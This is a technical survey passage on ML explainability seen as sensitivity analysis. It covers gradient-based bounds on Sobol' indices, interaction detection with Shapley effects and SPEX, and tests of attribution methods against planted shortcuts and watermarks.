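*Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (2025) is closest to sensitivity analysis as engineers practice it. It studies networks on analog hardware, where stored parameters are never exactly right, to identify which parameters are worth programming more precisely. The uncertainty in these inputs is real, so the analysis doesn't need artificial masks. The method handled networks with about 10,000 and 200,000 parameters but estimated only first-order indices, although, according to the paper, interactions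 are probably important in such networks.

### What squared gradients can rule out

An auditor with access to gradients can use SmoothGrad-Squared to get an upper bound on the total index with less computation. Sensitivity analysts developed the same average of squared gradients independently of saliency maps, and they call it a derivative-based global sensitivity measure.

To derive the limit, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input, and let g be the sum of all the terms in the variance decomposition that contain xᵢ. The total index is Var(g)/Var(f). The remaining terms do not contain xᵢ, so f and g have the same gradient for xᵢ. Under Gaussian noise, g splits into uncorrelated polynomial parts. Let vₖ be the variance of the parts with degree k in xᵢ, where k is at least 1. Then

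Var(g) = v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + …

σ² · E[(∂f/∂xᵢ)²] = v₁ + 2v₂ + 3v₃ + …

Taking the gradient multiplies the contribution of each part by its degree, so the lower line can never be smaller than the upper one. Dividing by the variance of the output gives

Tᵢ ≤ σ² · E[(∂f/∂xᵢ)²] / Var(f)

Roustant and colleagues reach the same result through the Poincaré inequality, which bounds a function's variance using its average squared slope. The bound is exact if the function is linear in xᵢ. For x₁ + x₂ with standard normal inputs, the bound is 0.5 for each input, equal to the true index.

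Plain SmoothGrad cannot provide an upper limit, because squaring the average gradient keeps only the variance of the purely linear part and drops everything else. SmoothGrad does provide a lower limit. Kucherenko and Song (2016), in *Derivative-based Global Sensitivity Measures and Their Link with Sobol' Sensitivity Indices*, prove that

σ² · (E[∂f/∂xᵢ])² / Var(f) ≤ Tᵢ

The left side is also the squared correlation between the noise in feature i and the output. The table shows both limits for functions from earlier examples, with σ = 0.1.

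| Function and input | Lower limit, from SmoothGrad | Total index | Upper limit, from SmoothGrad-Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's model near the kink: income | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Lender's model near the kink: collateral | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| x₁ + 0.1 sin(50x₁) + 4x₂: x₁ | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.77 |
| x₁ + 0.1 sin(50x₁) + 4x₂: x₂ | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| x² at x = 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

An auditor who has run SmoothGrad can compute both limits from the same noisy gradients with almost no extra computation. The feature matters in this neighborhood if the lower limit is high, and hardly matters if the upper limit is low. If the upper limit is 0.03, the auditor can state that the feature accounts for at most 3% of the variance in the output under Gaussian noise of this size around this input.

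As with the Ishigami function, the upper limits can rank inputs in the wrong order, because each may exceed its index by a different factor. Kucherenko and Song tested a function with six inputs, each uniform between 0 and 1. The input x₁ had the largest limit but the fourth-largest total index, while x₂ had the fifth-largest limit but the second-largest index. Four of the six limits were above 1, which is already the maximum for a total index, so they gave no information about the size of those indices. *Derivative based global sensitivity analysis and its entropic link* (2023) studies a similar limit for an index based on entropy instead of variance. The limit and the index ranked the inputs in the same order for about three quarters of 1,000 random functions.

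Lamboni, Iooss and colleagues (2012), in *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures*, show that the limit works well for identifying inputs that can be dropped. Their test function had 20 inputs, ten of which had almost no influence. The limit was never above 0.014 for those ten, so an analyst could have safely dropped them all. Among the other ten, one input with a total index of 0.165 had a limit of 7.98. Computing the limits took 210,000 runs, compared with 4.4 million for the indices, even though the gradients had to be estimated from small changes to each input.

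They also show that an analyst who forgets to multiply the squared gradients by the variance of the input can miss an important input. In a model of a flooding river, the raw squared gradients suggested that the river's maximum flow did not affect flooding, although it had the largest total index, 0.35. The flow is measured in cubic meters per second and takes large values, so its gradient per unit is tiny. The same would happen to income in dollars in a credit model that also uses a ratio between 0 and 1. The problem does not arise in images, because SmoothGrad normally adds the same amount of noise to every pixel.

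In an image, the upper limits for the values in a region can be added to give an upper limit on the share of variance that the region causes, alone or together with the rest of the image. If the sum for a watermark or a background is small, an auditor could conclude that that region has little effect on the output. Comparing each limit with a cut-off such as 5% is not enough, because nearly all of the 150,528 limits would fall below it, including those for the object.

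The estimate of the limit also has sampling error. Suppose a feature affects the output in only 2% of noisy copies. With 50 samples, there is a 36% chance that every gradient for the feature is zero, which would make the estimated limit exactly 0. An auditor needs many more samples to rule a feature out than to produce a clean-looking map.

Heredia, Joulin and Roustant (2024), in *On one dimensional weighted Poincaré inequalities for global sensitivity analysis*, tighten the limits by weighting the squared gradient according to the input's value. The weighting clearly improved the limits for a flood model and extends the method to some heavy-tailed distributions. The best weight depends on the shape of the input's effect, which an auditor would first have to estimate.

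### What does not carry over from simulations to networks

**Artificial inputs.** An engineer can usually run a simulation with any combination of inputs within their ranges, and the equations still apply. An image classifier, however, learned from photographs, and a photograph overlaid with a checkerboard of 121 dark and light squares is unlike anything in its training data. The indices correctly describe how the network responds to such images, but it may respond differently to ordinary ones.

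*Improving the Perturbation-Based Explanation of Deepfake Detectors* (2025) uses adversarially generated samples for the perturbations in LIME, SHAP, RISE and the Sobol method. This makes the perturbed images more natural, but the explanation then depends on the method used to generate the samples.

Masks that darken an image can also miss regions that the classifier relies on. If a square is already black, multiplying its pixels by any number leaves it unchanged, so its total index is 0. A classifier might recognize a black cat by its color, and the cat's fur would still have a total index of 0. Blurring has the same problem with areas of uniform color. A total index of 0 therefore rules out reliance on an input only for the changes that the masks make.

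*Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (2018) suggests that the relative importance of inputs may stay the same under a change of distribution even when the indices change. An auditor can't count on this for masks, because removing fewer words from the film reviews changed their order of importance enough to improve the deletion score considerably.

A total index measures variance, which is never negative, so a rejected applicant cannot learn from it whether income raised or lowered their score. For images, Fel and colleagues suggest taking the sign from occlusion, by blacking out one square of the original image and checking whether the output falls. But this sign describes one change to the full image, while the index averages over thousands of masked images, and in some of those the square may have the opposite effect.

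Adding the sign gave mixed results. On Pascal VOC photographs, the highest-scoring pixel fell inside the hand-drawn box around the object in 89.8% of cases for VGG16, up from 87.7%. For ResNet50, the share fell from 89.6% to 86.7%. Always choosing the center of the image gives 69.6%. The deletion score on ResNet50V2 also got worse, rising from 0.121 to 0.145.

In a model of a river, the inputs are quantities with familiar names, such as flow and width. When the inputs are squares of an image, a square about 20 pixels wide may contain half an ear and some grass, and the index does not separate them. Enlarging the grid smoothly makes the map look more precise than it is. The concepts in *FACE* are closer to what an auditor wants to ask about, but the auditor must also check that each concept corresponds to its label.

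The Sobol method varies all the squares at once, so it is global in the space of masks, but it explains only a single photograph. It cannot show that a classifier relies on backgrounds in general. It also divides by the variance of the output, which hides how much the output changed. If masking moves a probability only between 0.98 and 0.99, the indices can look the same as if it had moved between 0 and 1. Reporting the variance next to the map would solve this.

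### The case for uniting the fields

Scholbeck and colleagues support their view of interpretation as a form of sensitivity analysis by describing machine learning as a chain of functions. One function turns data and training settings into a model, and another turns the model, some data and the explanation's settings into an explanation. An analyst can then study how sensitive each function's output is to its inputs. One of their examples is the work by Bansal and colleagues on how settings affect heat maps.

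One tool they say machine-learning researchers redeveloped is the partial dependence plot, which shows how a model's average output changes as one feature varies. It became known in machine learning in 2001, but it is based on a decomposition that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1948. Sensitivity analysts have also been grouping inputs for decades, while machine-learning researchers started doing so only recently.

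Sensitivity analysts define what "important" means before they choose a method. In machine learning, Scholbeck and colleagues write, the method often determines the meaning, and nobody has defined a true feature importance to check the scores against. Sensitivity analysts also have an established workflow in which they screen out unimportant inputs with a method that takes little compute, then use their remaining model runs on the rest. An auditor could do the same by using squared gradients to rule out unimportant regions and computing total indices for the others. Sensitivity analysts also practice sensitivity auditing, which examines a model's purpose, its assumptions and the interests of the people affected.

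One objection is that attribution methods count as sensitivity analysis almost by definition. Scholbeck and colleagues define sensitivity analysis as the study of how a model's inputs influence its output, and nearly every attribution method fits that description. But fitting the definition does not mean that a particular index suits a particular network. The early Sobol method for images adopted the estimator but left out the intervals, which attribution methods lacked most.

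Scholbeck and colleagues note that when features are dependent, sampling them independently produces combinations that the model never saw in training. They find some justification for the reply that the outputs for such combinations still describe the model accurately. But they question the value of an explanation if the model's behavior there reflects nothing in the real world. For an audit, the reply is stronger than they allow, because a lender's model may one day be used to score an unusual applicant. Still, an auditor should report separately any finding that rests only on combinations no applicant has. Scholbeck and colleagues suggest computing gradients only where there is plenty of training data, which would help with this.

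They also point out that sensitivity analysis of a model cannot show whether a feature causes the real outcome. This limitation is serious for a scientist but less so for an auditor who only asks what the model does.

*Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a doctoral thesis that includes the Sobol method, gives a different reason for caution. Fel and colleagues tested attribution methods with users and found them sufficient for finding biases in simpler cases but of little use for understanding models in complex ones. Fel suggests that heat maps may reveal too little, because they show which parts of an image influence a network's output but not which features the network detects there. A better estimator of the same map would not supply that information. Many audit questions are simpler, such as whether a classifier relies on a watermark, and a map whose error is known may be enough to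 answer them.

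## Interaction effects

Some audit questions concern a combination of attributes, such as whether a lender penalizes applicants who are both old and female. Separate scores for age and sex may not answer this, because the penalty may come from an interaction between the two.

### The product of two inputs

The simplest interaction is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂. Suppose we add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to both inputs at (0, 0). The gradient for each input is the other input, which averages to zero, so SmoothGrad gives both inputs 0 at every σ. The first-order indices are also 0, because fixing either input leaves the average output at zero. But both total indices are 1, since all of the output's variance, σ⁴, comes from the interaction between the inputs. For x₁, the upper bound on the total index from squared gradients is σ² · E[x₂²] / σ⁴ = 1, which is exact because the function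 is linear in each input.

If we start at (1, 1) instead and write the noise as σz₁ and σz₂, the function becomes

f = 1 + σz₁ + σz₂ + σ²z₁z₂

The three noise terms have variances of σ², σ² and σ⁴, so the interaction's share of the total is σ²/(2 + σ²). This share is one third when σ = 1 and about 0.5% when σ = 0.1.

| Function and starting point | SmoothGrad | First-order index | Total index | Upper limit |
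|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ at (0, 0), any σ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x₁x₂ at (1, 1), σ = 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| x₁x₂ at (1, 1), σ = 0.1 | 1 | 0.498 | 0.502 | 0.502 |
| x₁ + x₂, any point and σ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

SmoothGrad gives the same scores in the last three rows, although only the sum has no interaction. VarGrad is more useful here because it gives an upper limit on the share of variance due to an input's interactions. SmoothGrad's lower limit on the total index is also a lower limit on the first-order index, so that share can't exceed the gap between the total index's upper and lower limits, which equals σ² · VarGrad / Var(f). A small gap therefore rules out all but small interactions in the neighborhood, but a large gap may come from curvature in a single input, as with x².

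A small σ can make an interaction look negligible even when larger changes to the inputs would reveal it. At (1, 1), setting either input to zero lowers the output by 1, and setting both to zero also lowers it by 1, not by the 2 expected if their effects were additive.

### Testing one combination

Suppose a lender subtracts 10 points from the scores of applicants who have both attribute A and attribute B, that 10% of applicants have each attribute, and that the two are independent. The rule then affects 1% of applicants. An auditor who compares everyone with A to everyone without it finds an average gap of only 1 point, and the same is true for B. The interaction accounts for 82% of the variance that the rule causes. If half of all applicants had each attribute, the gap would be 5 points and the interaction would account for a third of the variance. Checking attributes one at a time therefore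 works worst for small groups.

An auditor who already suspects this combination can test it with four versions of the same application:

f(A and B) − f(A only) − f(B only) + f(neither)

The result is −10 for this lender and would be 0 if the model just added the effects of A and B. *Sobol’ Indices* (Owen, 2016) gives a general version of this test for independent inputs. The auditor draws a random input and a second value for each of the two features, computes the same four-way difference, squares it, and averages over many draws. A quarter of that average is the combined variance of all interactions that contain both features, including those that also involve other features. For x₁x₂, this variance is σ⁴ at both starting points.

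### How Shapley values divide an interaction

For the function x₁x₂ at (1, 1), SHAP with a baseline of zeros gives x₁ and x₂ a score of 0.5 each. It gives the same scores for (x₁ + x₂)/2, which has no interaction.

Owen illustrates the division with three people who would each earn 4 million francs alone. A and B together earn 9 million, A and C 10 million, B and C 11 million, and all three 15 million. Compared with working alone, the pairs therefore gain 1, 2 and 3 million. Adding these gains to the 12 million from working alone predicts 18 million for the full team, so the three-way interaction is −3 million. The Shapley value splits each interaction equally among its members, so A gets 4 + 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 4.5 million. In general,

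φᵢ = Σ m(T) / |T|

where the sum runs over every set T that contains i, |T| is its size, and m(T) is the effect of the set beyond the effects of its smaller subsets.

Art Owen, a statistician, applied the same rule to variance in 2014. An input's Shapley effect is its own first-order share plus an equal part of every interaction it belongs to. If the inputs are independent, it follows that

first-order index ≤ Shapley effect ≤ total index

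In the lender's model, with income, collateral and years between 0 and 2, income has a Shapley effect of 0.38, between its first-order index of 0.31 and its total index of 0.46. Unlike total indices, Shapley effects always add up to 1.

But an input's Shapley effect does not show how much of its share comes from interactions. Both inputs have a Shapley effect of 0.5 in all four rows of the table above, from the pure interaction to the plain sum. An auditor can tell these cases apart only by also reporting the first-order and total indices. *A Shapley--Owen Index for Interaction Quantification*, by Rabitti and Borgonovo, makes the same criticism and proposes a separate index for interactions.

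### Correlated inputs

Shapley effects are most useful when inputs are correlated. In the earlier sum of two features with a correlation of 0.98, each feature has a first-order index of 0.99 but a total index of only 0.01, because once one feature is known, the other can hardly vary. An auditor who dropped every input with a total index below 5% would drop both, even though the model uses no other inputs. The Shapley effects are 0.5 each.

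Shapley effects use the Shapley formula, where the value of a set of inputs is the share of output variance predictable from those inputs alone. They are never negative and add up to 1.

Owen's inequality can fail when inputs are correlated. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017) studies X₁ + X₂X₃, where X₁ and X₃ are correlated. If all variances are 1 and the correlation is 0.7, the paper's formulas give X₃ a first-order index of 0.245, a total index of 0.255 and a Shapley effect of 0.29, which is above both.

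They also show that an input the model never uses can get a positive share. If the output equals X₁, and X₂ has a correlation of ρ with X₁, the Shapley effect of X₂ is ρ²/2. Suppose a lender's model uses only income, and a numerical postcode has a correlation of 0.8 with income. Under their assumption of normal distributions, the postcode gets a share of 0.32. This share reflects a real pattern, since scores differ between postcodes, but an auditor who took it to mean that the model uses the postcode would raise a false alarm. *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues, 2022) replaces the equal split used in Shapley effects with a proportional one that gives such an input a share of 0.

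With correlated inputs, a Shapley effect also mixes interaction with correlation, which *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) still lists as an unsolved limitation of the index. The calculation also requires a lot of computation because it involves every subset of the inputs. *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis* proposes random sampling to make it practical, but Iooss and Prieur still used 730,000 runs for the three-input Ishigami function. They got similar results with an emulator fitted to 200 runs.

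### Searching for interactions among a thousand features

A text of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs of words and about 166 million triples, far too many to test one by one. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, make the search feasible by assuming that only a few interactions matter and that each involves few features, usually fewer than five. Their method masks some of the words, runs the model, and describes the output for every possible mask as

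f(m) = Σₖ (−1)^(m·k) F(k)

Here m records which words remain, k is a set of words, and m·k is the number of words in k that remain. The sum is called a Fourier transform. If each word remains with probability one half, F(k)² is the variance of the term for set k in Sobol's decomposition, so searching for large coefficients means looking for the sets that account for most of the variance.

The search works like this:

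1. Run the model on 256 masks whose pattern sorts all the coefficients into 256 groups. Transforming the outputs gives the sum of each group. Because few coefficients are large, many groups contain only one large coefficient.
2. Repeat the runs with a fixed selection of words switched between masked and unmasked. This reverses a coefficient's sign if its set contains an odd number of the switched words. After many such selections, the pattern of signs identifies the set. The selections come from an error-correcting code, which tolerates a few wrong signs.
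3. Subtract each coefficient found from the other sums that include it. This may leave another large coefficient alone in its group, so repeat until no more appear.

Kang and colleagues use three groupings. For inputs of 974 to 1,992 features, each grouping needs 56 versions of its masks, so one explanation takes 3 × 256 × 56 = 43,008 model runs.

Accuracy is R², the share of variance in the model's outputs that an explanation predicts on 10,000 new random masks. The additive methods in the table are LIME and the Banzhaf value, which averages a feature's effect over all sets of the other features. "All pairs" fits every pair of features, and a dash means there were too many pairs to fit. DROP and HotpotQA are question-answering datasets.

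| Task and input length | SPEX | Best additive method | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | — |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.48 | — |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | — |

Interactions clearly improve the predictions, but on the shorter inputs, pairwise interactions alone account for most of the gain. SHAP often had a negative R², meaning its predictions were worse than always guessing the average. This comparison is unfair to SHAP, because its scores are meant to add up to the full output rather than predict the output for masked inputs.

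Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered wrongly 92% of the time. SHAP attributed most of the error to the two uses of "trolley", while SPEX identified an interaction between those two words, "pulling" and "lever". *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing "trolley" with a synonym had little effect, but replacing all four words nearly eliminated the errors. This is good evidence that SHAP's explanation was incomplete. The evidence for the interaction would be stronger if the researchers had also tried replacing only "pulling" and "lever".

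### Fewer runs, with a further assumption

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reached the same accuracy as SPEX with about a tenth of the model runs. They assume that interactions are hierarchical, so that if three words interact strongly, pairs of those words usually do too. Their method runs the model on randomly masked inputs, fits boosted decision trees to the outputs, and calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly. About 200 coefficients preserved nearly all of the accuracy.

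The tests used inputs of up to 512 words, with 4,096 to 16,384 runs for a 256-word review. ProxySPEX was 15% to 25% more accurate on average than an additive model fitted to the same runs. With so few runs, SPEX often did worse than the additive model, so an auditor limited to that many runs might be better off ignoring interactions than searching for them with SPEX.

The evidence that interactions are hierarchical comes from film reviews and captioned images. For interactions with the largest coefficients, more than 80% of the sets left after removing one feature also had coefficients among the largest. But Butler and colleagues measured this only on coefficients that SPEX had found, so the result does not show that the interactions SPEX missed are hierarchical.

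*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, May 2026) introduced ProxySHAP, which had lower error than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets. Like ProxySPEX, it fits trees, but it can then estimate the interactions in what the trees failed to predict and add them as a correction. For n features and interactions of up to k features, the upper bound on the correction's variance is proportional to nᵏ⁻¹ divided by the number of runs. Keeping that bound small for triples among 1,000 words would take well over a million runs. Thies and colleagues therefore recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 features.

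Attribution may not need to account for interactions on some tasks. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the attention heads that a language model uses for mathematics. An additive search of all 1,024 heads with 300 runs did about as well as a ProxySPEX search of 96 heads with 500 runs. However, the original ProxySPEX experiments used 5,000 runs for a search of that size.

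### What it means to find no interaction

A search that finds no interaction between age and sex may have missed one in the model that violates the search's assumptions. Trees are likely to miss a pure interaction such as x₁x₂ around (0, 0), because they split on whichever feature most reduces the error, and neither feature reduces it alone. The trees performed worse when Butler and colleagues simulated interactions of five features without any smaller ones. ProxySHAP's trees also give exactly 0 to any set of features that never appear together on one path through a tree, and without the correction, that 0 is weak evidence about the model.

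SPEX can miss large combinations. Its error-correcting code is guaranteed to identify a set of features only if the number of features plus the number of wrong signs is at most five. Suppose a classifier's output jumps by 5 when ten particular words are all present, and otherwise has a variance of 1. Only one random mask in 1,024 keeps all ten words, so the jump accounts for just 2.4% of the variance, spread over 1,023 tiny coefficients. An explanation could miss the jump and still have an R² of 0.97. If an auditor checked the explanation on 1,000 new masks, there would be a 38% chance that none contained all ten words.

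The auditor should report R² with any negative finding. For the longest film reviews, SPEX had an R² of 0.71. The classifier always gives the same output for the same mask, so the other 29% of the variance must come from coefficients that SPEX missed or estimated badly. Some of these could be interaction coefficients.

Total indices can put an upper bound on the combined size of all interactions without a search for individual ones. When inputs are independent, the sum of the total indices minus 1 is at least the share of variance due to interactions. Owen describes a function of 500 inputs for which the sum was between 1.0036 and 1.0068, so interactions accounted for less than 0.7% of the variance. Interactions this small could still include a severe penalty for a very small group.

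For a particular pair, the four-way difference is better evidence. If it is 0 in all 299 random draws (1,196 runs), the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the two features interact in at most 1% of such draws. Testing all 435 pairs in a credit model with 30 inputs would take about 520,000 runs, or 1.6 million with a Bonferroni correction. That many runs is practical for a small credit model but not for a large language model.

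## Tests against models whose behavior is known

Sensitivity analysts test their estimators on functions whose sensitivity indices they can calculate. Researchers can test attribution methods in much the same way, by building the data or the model so that they know beforehand which inputs matter. But a feature can matter in two senses, and an attribution that is right in one sense can be wrong in the other.

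### Two kinds of ground truth

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) separates ground truth about the data, meaning the features that carry information about the label, from ground truth about the model, meaning the features that influence its output. An audit of model behavior needs ground truth about the model, which covers all the features that influence the output, including any that should not.

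Suppose a lender wants to know an applicant's usual bank balance, s. The model has two features: the balance on the day of the application, x₁ = s + d, where d is a seasonal swing, and the swing itself, x₂ = d. If s and d are independent, x₂ on its own carries no information about s, but the model f = x₁ − x₂ predicts s perfectly. Without x₂, the best linear model would leave half of the variance in s unexplained if s and d have equal variance.

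The gradient gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of −1. These scores describe the model exactly, but they don't correctly show which features are informative about s, because x₂ should get 0. Statisticians call a feature like x₂ a suppressor.

The lender's model may ignore postcodes even if they predict repayment. An attribution score of 0 for the postcode would then describe the model correctly but not the data.

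### Randomized networks

An attribution should at least change when the model does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones in stages, from the output back to the input (17 stages for the Inception classifier), and compared the attribution map at each stage with the original. They also shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorize more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images, so its maps should differ from those of one trained on the correct labels.

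The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, so an auditor would have seen nearly the same explanation for a network that had learned nothing.

SmoothGrad did well. Its maps changed substantially when the labels were random, as the plain gradient's did. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), SmoothGrad's maps also change far more than those of Integrated Gradients when the weights are random. One would expect this from a method that computes the exact gradient of a blurred model.

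Integrated Gradients maps still looked like the original after many layers had random weights, and the ranking by absolute score stayed similar. But the correlation between the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The two measures differ because the method multiplies gradients by the input. Suppose a white digit covers 20% of an otherwise black image. If we multiply the pixels by two unrelated sets of random gradients, both maps are 0 in the black 80%. The rank correlation between the maps is then 0.98 for absolute values but about 0 for signed values.

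*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) left out this multiplication and found that Integrated Gradients then responded to random weights, with or without SmoothGrad. It also found that as the weights became random, infidelity rose sharply from the second or third layer on, but maximum sensitivity, the stability measure, stayed almost the same. An auditor therefore could not have detected the random weights from a stability score.

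Passing these tests is weak evidence of faithfulness. An explainer that computed the gradient and then shuffled the scores among the pixels would also pass, because its output depends on the weights. Failing is also less conclusive than it seems. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the data. It used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, even guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and gave a visibly different map for a random network.

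### Shortcuts planted in the training data

An auditor is more likely to worry about a shortcut, such as a hospital tag that appears mostly on one kind of X-ray. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to use such shortcuts. They added a signal (a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. They counted a network as relying on the signal if adding it to images from other classes switched more than 85% of the predictions to that class. For a normal network, the figure had to be below 10%. This test provides ground truth about the model because it uses the network's own predictions.

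They then compared each attribution map for a tagged image with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. The table gives the structural similarity for SmoothGrad.

| Images | Network that relies on the tag | Normal network |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Dog breeds | 0.76 | 0.73 |

Only the gap for hand X-rays is larger than its standard error. On the other two datasets, an auditor who sees a highlighted tag learns almost nothing about whether the network uses it. The plain gradient and Integrated Gradients had the same problem. Structural similarity also counts the areas where both maps are blank, which probably raises the scores in both columns and makes the networks harder to tell apart. All methods did poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

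The study mainly tested whether someone who did not know about the tag and had only ordinary images could tell from a map that something was wrong. SmoothGrad's maps from the two kinds of network had a similarity of 0.33 to 0.41 on such images, and Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the methods give no clear warning. But this measure does not control for the random seed. Networks that differ only in their seed also produce dissimilar maps, so neither a high nor a low similarity would identify the defective network. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different measure and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts.

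The 2022 study also had 200 people rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. For the classifier that relied on a shortcut, the median rating was 4 with no explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad, so the maps made people more hesitant but did not lead them to reject it. Telling participants about possible shortcuts did not lower the rating with SmoothGrad. The only group that rejected the classifier (median 2) had been told about possible shortcuts and used TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user defines with examples.

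### Cats, dogs and a watermark

In a well-known success story for attribution, Lapuschkin and colleagues noticed in 2019 that a heat map highlighted a photographer's watermark, and then found that the watermark was much more common in one class of images. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (February 2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether such a map really shows what the network has learned. They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, and made three training sets by adding a translucent watermark near the top of some images:

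- class-linked: 80% of dogs and 20% of cats have the watermark
- balanced: half of each have it
- none: no image has it

For each version they trained 25 small convolutional networks, using five data splits and five random starts. The next table shows the percentage of the time that a network gave a random dog a higher "dog" score than a random cat. Guessing would give 50%.

| Training images | Class-linked test images | Balanced test images | No watermarks in test |
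|---|---|---|---|
| Class-linked | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Balanced | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| None | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The networks in the first row clearly used the watermark, since they did much worse once it stopped predicting the class.

Clark and colleagues then ran five attribution methods on every test image, with and without the watermark. The methods were Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP, deconvolution (a relative of guided backpropagation) and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). They divided the average absolute score of the watermark's pixels by the average over the whole image, so a ratio of 2 means that the watermark gets twice the score it would get if scores were spread evenly. The first three columns of numbers below are for cats with a watermark. The last two give R², the share of variation in this ratio that a factor explains, for cats and dogs together.

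| Method | Class-linked | Balanced | None | R², watermark in test image | R², class-linked or balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| GradientSHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 | 0.63 | 0.02 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 | 0.54 | 0.03 |
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 | 0.45 | 0.02 |

Without the watermark, the same pixels scored between 1.0 and 1.2. A simple edge-detection filter, which uses no network, gave the watermark 1.79. Results were similar when the watermark's position varied. Clark and colleagues conclude that conspicuous features of the test image, such as brightness and edges, affect the scores far more than anything the network learned.

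The R² of 0.03 understates the difference an auditor would see because it was calculated from images with and without the watermark together. The large effect of the watermark's presence therefore counts as variation that training does not explain. For watermarked images alone, the published averages and standard errors imply an R² of roughly 0.09 to 0.19, depending on the method.

That is still weak evidence for an audit. Suppose someone has Integrated Gradients scores for two different watermarked cat images, one score averaged over five class-linked networks and the other over five balanced networks. Even with this averaging, choosing the higher score would identify the class-linked networks only about 69% of the time.

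### Can a network respond to a watermark it has never seen?

The watermark received its highest attribution scores in networks that had never seen it in training. A defender of attribution could reply that these scores are correct. A network may respond to an unfamiliar pattern, and an accurate explanation of that network must then give the pattern a high score, even though the pattern carries no information about cats and dogs.

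The accuracy figures support this reply for the networks trained without watermarks. Their accuracy fell from 89.8% on plain images to 87.1% on balanced ones, so the watermark changes their outputs. It fell further, to 84.7%, when most of the watermarked animals were dogs, which suggests that on average the watermark pushes these networks toward "cat". It would therefore be unfair for a test to treat every high score for these networks as an error.

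The reply is weaker for the balanced networks. If the watermark pushed their outputs toward either class, they would score differently on class-linked test images than on balanced ones, but they scored 88.7 and 88.6 respectively. The class-linked networks scored 92.3 and 79.0 on the same two sets. The watermark's average push is therefore large in the class-linked networks and close to zero in the balanced ones, yet Integrated Gradients gives 1.89 for the former and 1.72 for the latter.

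Part of this mismatch may come from the ratio's use of absolute values. If two watermark pixels have scores of +5 and −5, their effects cancel, but the ratio counts both as important. A balanced network may also use the watermark as a suppressor, subtracting it from the fur underneath. Individual pixels would then matter even though the watermark as a whole did not favor either class. The accuracy figures can't rule this out because they show only how the networks rank animals. Clark and colleagues did not measure how much each output changed when they added the watermark.

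Measuring the watermark's effect takes two model runs per photograph, one with the watermark and one without. Integrated Gradients also gives this effect, because its signed scores add up to the output minus the output at the baseline. Subtracting the total for the plain photograph from the total for the watermarked one cancels the baseline and leaves the watermark's effect on the output. A heat map of absolute scores omits the signs needed for this calculation.

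Another experiment by Clark and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the reply. They reversed the color coding, so that 0 meant white and 1 meant black, and retrained the networks. The photographs looked the same and accuracy hardly changed. But with GradientSHAP and LRP-ε, the watermarked area now scored lower with the watermark than without it, regardless of how the network was trained. Integrated Gradients showed the same reversal for the class-linked and balanced networks. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still scored the area higher with the watermark.

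The baseline probably explains the reversal better than how conspicuous the watermark is. Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP multiply gradients by the input's distance from a baseline of zeros, which is a black image under one coding and a white image under the other. A bright watermark is farther from black than from white, so the multiplier is larger under the first coding. An auditor's finding that a classifier relies on a watermark may therefore result from the choice of baseline.

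The paper's other study varied the brightness of whole photographs of animals and vehicles. Every method except deconvolution gave the brightness values more weight in brighter images, whether or not brightness had predicted the class in training. Deconvolution avoided this failure, responding to changes in brightness only in the networks for which brightness had predicted the class.

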